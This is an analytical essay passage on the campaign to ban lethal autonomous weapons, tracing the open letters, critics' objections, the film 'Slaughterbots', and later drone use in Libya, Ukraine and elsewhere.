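Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced a response by Tegmark, Russell and Walsh, and thanked Wallace for airing the disagreement in public. A ban could be both unrealistic and dangerous if honest governments obeyed it and others did not. An article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, made this argument in 2017, warning that a ban could stop law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves. The exemption for defensive weapons partly answers this objection, but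 it creates the vagueness already described.

Two days after the letter's launch, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attacked it in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because people program it and commanders decide to use it. Walsh replied in The Conversation that this was false, citing the Korean sentry robot. Galliott was addressing who is responsible for a death, whereas Walsh was addressing who chooses the victim.

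Galliott also suspected that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots. Walsh replied, correctly, that the letter does not discuss sentience, but Dvorsky's worries suggest that Galliott was partly right about the signatories. Walsh answered the charge that UN bans are "virtually useless" by saying that countries had destroyed 46 million landmines since the treaty against them. He also complained that Galliott never explained where an arms race would end.

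Walsh overstated his case by listing the US Department of Defense, "for the time being", among the supporters of a ban. Ganascia and colleagues made a similar mistake in arguing against the letter, writing that the Pentagon had already adopted a ten-year moratorium and that the letter was therefore somewhat irrelevant. The Pentagon's directive required senior officials to approve such weapons but did not prohibit them, and American diplomats in Geneva had explicitly kept the option open.

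In August Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, suggested in the New York Times that cameras and software could make landmines safer by distinguishing a child from an adult or an animal. The Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach (2015), in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, pointed out that armies bury most landmines, so the camera would be looking at dirt. His more serious objection was that a supposedly safer landmine would make it easier to bring back a weapon that 161 countries had renounced. But Wallach admitted that autonomous weapons have clear benefits and that no inspection system would be foolproof. (Ganascia and colleagues later quoted a 2009 book he had co-written, to the effect that speculative dangers are no reason to stop AI research. They do not mention that he had since come out for a ban on the weapons.)

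Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was the hardest critic to answer because he shared the campaigners' concern for civilians. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he blames war crimes on revenge, frustration, poor training and sometimes pleasure in killing. He argues that a robot has none of these motives, does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and could report crimes by the human soldiers beside it. Arkin thought that if robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, there might be a moral duty to use them, and that a ban was therefore premature.

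Some of these benefits do not require autonomy. A soldier operating a robot from a safe distance does not need to shoot first either, and Vice suggests that software able to tell civilians from fighters could advise human soldiers instead of replacing them. Arkin is also thinking of an army that wants to obey the law, whereas Russell worried mainly about everyone else who might acquire the weapons.

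Arkin's and Russell's proposals were closer than their arguments. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving humanity from killer robots starts today, say scientists*, Arkin said that a moratorium on deployment made sense until robots had proved more ethical than people. He wrote elsewhere that if research shows that the technology cannot reduce harm to civilians, "then indeed it should be banned". He therefore disagreed with Russell mainly about research and development, though this is a large disagreement if the software is easy to copy once written.

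### Gas, germs and lasers

The signatories compared themselves with chemists and biologists, who had supported treaties that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. Ganascia and colleagues objected that German and French chemists had developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that the ban came from public horror at the results. They are right about gas, but biologists have a better record, as the 1966 letter to President Johnson shows.

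The word "successfully" is harder to defend. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built up the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found the programme. Autonomous weapons would be at least as hard to police, because their owners could change the code after an inspection.

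But the treaty did not fail completely, since germ weapons never spread as widely as Kalashnikovs. A government that has to hide a weapon cannot advertise it, export it openly or train a large army to use it, which makes a black market less likely. The precedent therefore gives more support to Russell's hope of keeping autonomous weapons away from terrorists and warlords than to his hope of preventing an arms race between great powers. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would need the agreement of the great powers, and they worry most about each other.

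The record of other bans is similarly mixed. The Cipher Brief notes that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad both used chemical weapons. Walsh's favourite precedent was the ban on blinding lasers, which the United States and China had developed before giving them up. That ban has held well, but armies lost little by it because they have other ways to disable an enemy. Landmines are more useful, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, the kind of fear that a ban on autonomous weapons would also have to survive.

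### From Davos to Melbourne

On 21 January 2016 Russell made the argument in a televised debate at the World Economic Forum in Davos, called "What If: Robots Go to War?". He predicted that "strategic arguments will win the day", according to Space War's *Scientists urge world to stop killer robots*, and again cited the American decision to give up biological weapons.

Unexpectedly, Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave the decision to kill to machines and pledged that his company would never do so. He wanted a human to decide when to deploy a weapon and to be able to stop it afterwards, according to AFP's *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (2016). This was a real concession, although BAE makes its money from submarines and fighter aircraft and would lose little from a ban on cheap swarms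 of autonomous weapons.

Later that year 40 AI researchers wrote to President Obama, and Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House. Neither the letter nor the visit persuaded the United States to support a treaty, though at least one American officer shared Russell's concern about the weapons. In 2017 Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

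Walsh organised a second open letter, from the founders of robotics and AI companies, and released it in Melbourne in August 2017. The CCW's expert group had been due to meet for the first time that week, but did not because a few countries had not paid their dues. According to *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university (UNSW), 116 founders from 26 countries signed the letter, including Musk, and Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics was the first to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) also lists Hassabis as a signatory.

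Russell had a smaller part in this letter. He signed it as a founder of the company Bayesian Logic. His statement in the press release, about "vast swarms of lethal microdrones", supplied the argument missing from the 2015 letter.

Many newspapers reported that the founders had called for a ban. The press release said so, but the letter only implores governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". In Wired, Simonite (2017) called the headlines misleading. The Cipher Brief quotes Rebecca Crootof of Yale, who thought the omission "clearly intentional", and suggests that the founders did not agree on a solution. Russell's own statement, however, explicitly asked for a treaty banning the weapons.

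### What the signatories' companies did next

The 2015 letter says that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons". In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google promised not to build weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, in an announcement co-written by Hassabis, who had signed both letters. Later that year Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

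The contracts do not disprove the claim about researchers. They covered military AI in general, which Russell does not oppose, and a company's policy is poor evidence of what its staff want to build. But the contracts do show that the staff's reluctance, if it still exists, can guarantee little, because managers can change a policy and a company needs only some of its researchers to be willing.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but that they might one day prove critical to national defence. This position is much weaker than the 2015 letter's, because it lasts only until the models improve. Tegmark responded on 27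 February that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

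## The film "Slaughterbots" and the dispute over its scenario

The open letters made headlines, but Russell doubted that the officials who read them knew what kind of weapon he meant. He told Crowder (2017), of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about a meeting with a very senior official from the US Defense Department. The official had assured him, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons would never seize control of the planet as Skynet does, the software that runs the robots in the *Terminator* films, and added that he had checked this with his experts. Russell was not worried about that. He reasoned that if someone in that job had misunderstood him so badly, probably everyone else had too, and that a film might make his concern clear.

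### From a one-page outline to a sales pitch

Russell wrote a one-page treatment and then happened to meet people at Space Digital, a British film and effects company, who could produce it. They wrote a script and revised it until, by his account, little of his treatment remained. The idea of a chief executive giving a sales presentation was entirely theirs. He thinks the title, one of 10 or 15 candidates, was probably theirs too. They had been calling the weapons "drones", which upset American officials, who did not want their piloted aircraft caught up in the treaty talks. Once they had roughly agreed on a script, the Future of Life Institute paid for the production.

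The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone that does a few tricks, then flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of "unstoppable" drones can kill half a city. The other storyline shows attacks by unknown perpetrators, partly through mock news reports. Drones break into the US Capitol and kill senators from one party. Others hunt down students who, according to DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018), have all shared the same critical video. Russell then appears for about 40 seconds and says the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising "technologies that we already have".

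The effects company created all the drones on computers, including the one in the executive's hand. The crew filmed the shots of armed police in Edinburgh, on a Sunday morning so that the streets would be empty. The campaign also put up a website for StratoEnergetics. *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* (Callender, 2017) described the website as part of a "shock campaign".

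### The premiere and two forecasts

Russell screened the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of the expert group's first meeting. Wareham reports that he showed it at a side event run by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that it was central to press coverage over the next two weeks. CNN called it perhaps the most nightmarish film of the year.

The film had over 2 million views by 22 December 2017, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), and over 2.5 million by August 2018. Blaxell (2022), in *Real Life Terminators*, gives nearly 3.5 million on YouTube in August 2022. But the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) claimed over 70 million views in November 2021. That is about twenty times the YouTube figure, so the institute was presumably counting copies on other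 sites.

The Russian ambassador complained in Geneva that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Three weeks later, Russell gave Crowder a much shorter estimate. He thought that he and some colleagues could, in a few months, make a single quadcopter that flew into a building, recognised a particular person and gave them a rose. He said a small, armed, mass-produced version that could dodge and attack in groups would take "a good engineering effort" but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project could produce it in less than two years.

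The campaigners did not always distinguish the component technologies from the complete weapon. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, Cussins (2017) wrote for the Future of Life Institute that Russell warns in the film that the technology it describes "already exists", but Russell was speaking about the component technologies. On the same day, The Irish News' *Scientists warn of dangers of 'killer' AI drones in dystopian film* (2017) reported that the campaign acknowledged that such technology did not yet exist.

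### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who had spoken alongside Russell in Geneva in 2015, attacked the film in IEEE Spectrum on 22 December. He thought it worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that engineers could build the drones but disputed four assumptions about what people would do with them, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full. The film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre considered these assumptions "questionable, at best", and some completely fanciful.

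He was most scornful of the film's treatment of defences. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. The film's larger drones blast holes in a wall to let the small ones in, but defenders would only need another layer of wire behind the wall.

Scharre thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, any more than anyone could stop them from driving cars into crowds, so a ban would not help with those weapons. But he expected governments to keep control of the sophisticated, mass-produced weapons that the film's scenario requires.

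He also doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are "fairly discriminate". This would matter if a treaty only restated the rule against indiscriminate weapons. Under Russell's definition, a drone that identifies a senator by his face and kills him without human approval is clearly an autonomous weapon.

Russell replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, together with Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. They focused on whether the drones could become weapons of mass destruction by sheer number, and still found this "plausible". They said Scharre's doubts about a ban were inconsistent with the historical record, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

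Russell had explained his reasoning more fully to Crowder in December. Chemical weapons are easy to make from recipes on the web, but nobody mass-produces them, because the treaty keeps large quantities off the market. A chemical company that receives an order for 500 tons of a precursor has to find out who the customer is. Drone manufacturers could be required to do the same. Such checks would do less to stop an army that makes its own drones.

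Russell was asked whether the film's executive was right that nothing could stop the drones. He replied that the executive would of course say so, but Russell himself knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and the Defense Department had been trying for more than a decade to do better. Friendly swarms might fight off hostile ones, but they would have to be in place beforehand almost everywhere an enemy might attack.

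Scharre's answer in February was friendlier. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he thanked the four for a thorough reply and said that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. Such disagreements, he wrote, have as much to do with "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" as with engineering. That seems right, and it limits how much either side's credentials should count. Even Scharre's years at the Pentagon could only partly help him predict what other governments would do.

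### Weaver's case for defences

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones, wanted governments to start paying for defences immediately. Weaver (2017), in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, feared that the weapons were inevitable and estimated that a factory could make them for roughly $200 each. At that price, the executive's $25 million would buy 125,000 drones, enough to kill half the people in a city of 250,000 only if every drone succeeds.

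Weaver accepted that the Pentagon was working on defences, but its research programme aimed to protect military convoys. Cities are harder to defend because the police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a crowded street, afford a million-dollar system on every corner, or keep secret equipment in patrol cars. He wanted defences cheap enough to buy in quantity and mild enough that a stray shot would "annoy or injure instead of maim or kill". To develop them, he proposed many small research grants from the National Science Foundation, with the Department of Homeland Security preparing the best ideas for production.

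This proposal is compatible with a treaty, and it would be of some use even if Scharre were right about terrorists, since he too expected them to build crude versions of the weapons. It also exposes a gap in his argument. Chicken wire may protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but most of the people in the film don't expect one.

### Who chose the target?

Few armed drones that have appeared since 2017 meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, because a human usually still picks the target.

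The best-known possible exception comes from Libya. In 2017, months before the film's premiere, a Turkish manufacturer unveiled the Kargu, an armed quadcopter. One side in the Libyan civil war used its successor, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote the following year that the fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds the word "autonomously" to this account. The panel did describe the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish that the drones had worked this way in that battle or that they had killed anyone. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) was therefore right to say that autonomous weapons "may have killed" people for the first time. The Future of Life Institute went further when it released a sequel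 to the film in November 2021, stating as fact that armies had used "slaughterbots" on the battlefield. The Kargu-2 is also the size of a dinner plate and can destroy vehicles, so even an autonomous attack by one would have differed somewhat from what the film showed.

In Ukraine, human pilots fly most of the small attack drones by video, but many newer models are partly autonomous. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target, then software takes over for the final approach, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target (Semafor, *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, October 2025). "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer says in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* reported in November 2024 that drones in Ukraine could target people by themselves, but that for the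 moment a human directed them to do so.

Russell did not foresee that jamming would push engineers in Ukraine towards making individual drones autonomous. He told Crowder that there was no real reason to make small numbers of drones autonomous, since human pilots were better, and that only someone launching tens of thousands would need to do without pilots. Weaver had noticed in 2017 that an autonomous weapon has no control link for an enemy to jam.

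According to an investigation that Undark cites, Israel used a data system called Lavender in Gaza to select people as targets from their patterns of behaviour, with "little human oversight". Lavender was not itself a weapon, but it resembles the part of the film in which software picks out students by what they have shared online.

The ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years now looks far too long. Choussat (2026) finds that most of the necessary technology already exists, since fist-sized drones fly reconnaissance at the front and semi-autonomous weapons such as Russia's V2U can track people. Semafor considers the remaining step, from following a target to finding one, mainly a matter of software. The film's premise about lethality has also held up, as a Swiss government drone centre tested a tiny explosive charge on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would have very little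 chance of surviving.

Russell's own estimate is harder to judge. A critic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out, three years after the film, that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were "not so easy or useful". *Drones* (2024), a blog post about the war in Ukraine, found that the war had still not produced slaughterbots seven years after the film, though it had taken "giant steps" towards them. But Russell's estimate of two years assumed a crash programme, and no government is known to have started one. The critic's point about usefulness is therefore a stronger objection than the one about ease. Both armies in Ukraine have had every reason to build whatever works, and they have mostly built drones that are larger than the film's and have a pilot.

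### Factories, nets and smugglers

Scharre's doubts about mass production now look partly wrong. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. That is more than Russell imagined in his shipping container, though the drones are of many kinds and most need an operator. Undark reported that the American company Anduril planned a factory to mass-produce autonomous weapons. In late 2025 the Pentagon began a programme to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones.

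Governments ordered these drones to kill soldiers and destroy vehicles, not to serve as weapons of mass destruction, which fits the other half of Scharre's point. But an army that has drones can also use them against civilians. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, and the cameras on those drones let their pilots see whom they were attacking. This supports Russell's view that accuracy protects civilians only if the weapon's owner wants to protect them. It also shows that an army can terrorise a city with drones that still need human pilots.

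Scharre was right that defences exist, and his chicken wire has turned out to be a reasonable guess. Both armies hang nets over roads near the front and jam each other's drones. The nets protect only particular roads and positions, and drones still get through the gaps. Jamming covers more ground, but it works by disrupting the link between drone and pilot. Full autonomy would therefore make jamming, one of the most useful current defences, much less effective, but nets would work about as well as they do now.

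Weaver had already noted in 2017 that drug cartels were producing armed drones and that the Islamic State was turning shop-bought drones into bombers. Scharre (2018) added two attacks from the weeks before his final article, one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but doubted that armed groups could reach a scale that would count as mass destruction. No group has come close to that scale so far. But governments have been less reliable than he assumed at keeping military weapons from such groups, partly because some governments supply them deliberately, as Iran has done for the Houthis in Yemen.

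The closest real attack to Russell's container scenario was by a state. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries it had smuggled deep into Russia, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers at their bases. The operation supported one of the weaker points in Russell's scenario by showing that distance gives little protection if attackers can drive the drones to the target. But it took a national intelligence agency a year and a half to prepare, and Ukraine's president said that every drone had its own pilot. A terrorist group would struggle to match the planning, and may not want to. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* objects that someone who wants to kill random civilians has cheaper ways to do it, such as a rifle or a truck. The objection does not apply to someone who wants to kill particular people and stay anonymous, as the attackers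 in the film do.

Scharre has since come to worry about a danger the film leaves out. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he asked how anyone could end a war that machines were fighting at superhuman speed, and compared the danger to a stock market "flash crash". According to a summary by his interviewer, Rodriguez, he considers a total ban unrealistic but wants "circuit breakers" to slow such a war down.

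### What viewers learned

Russell made "Slaughterbots" to correct the belief that the danger of autonomous weapons was a robot that hated people. The film made that belief harder to hold, and newspapers gradually began to illustrate articles about these weapons with its stills instead of pictures of the Terminator.

Russell also reports that many of his AI colleagues took the executive's presentation for a real one. He thinks their reaction reflects the state of the technology in 2017. It also suggests that the film could mislead, since these were the viewers best able to spot a fake, and a less expert audience could easily have come away thinking that such drones were already on sale. The most misleading part is the executive's boast that nothing can stop the drones, because neither the other characters nor Russell, in his closing words, contradict it. A salesman's exaggeration is fair in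 a drama, but a film meant to inform diplomats about a risk should have corrected it.

Reviewers' opinions of the film mostly matched their opinions of a ban. In Mind Matters, the engineer Robert Marks complained that the film stereotyped weapons developers as warmongers, and he preferred to invest in countermeasures. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, a debate between two academics, Wright welcomed the film as a wake-up call, while his opponent worried that over-dramatic films would cause panic and wanted calm discussion.

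No published study seems to have measured how the film changed its audience's beliefs, so the claims about panic and enlightenment are both guesses. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes the closest research, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers gave people information about targeting risks and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded to the risks in similar ways, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. But the experiment dealt with the risk that a weapon might hit the wrong target, while the drones in "Slaughterbots" hit the people they were sent to kill.
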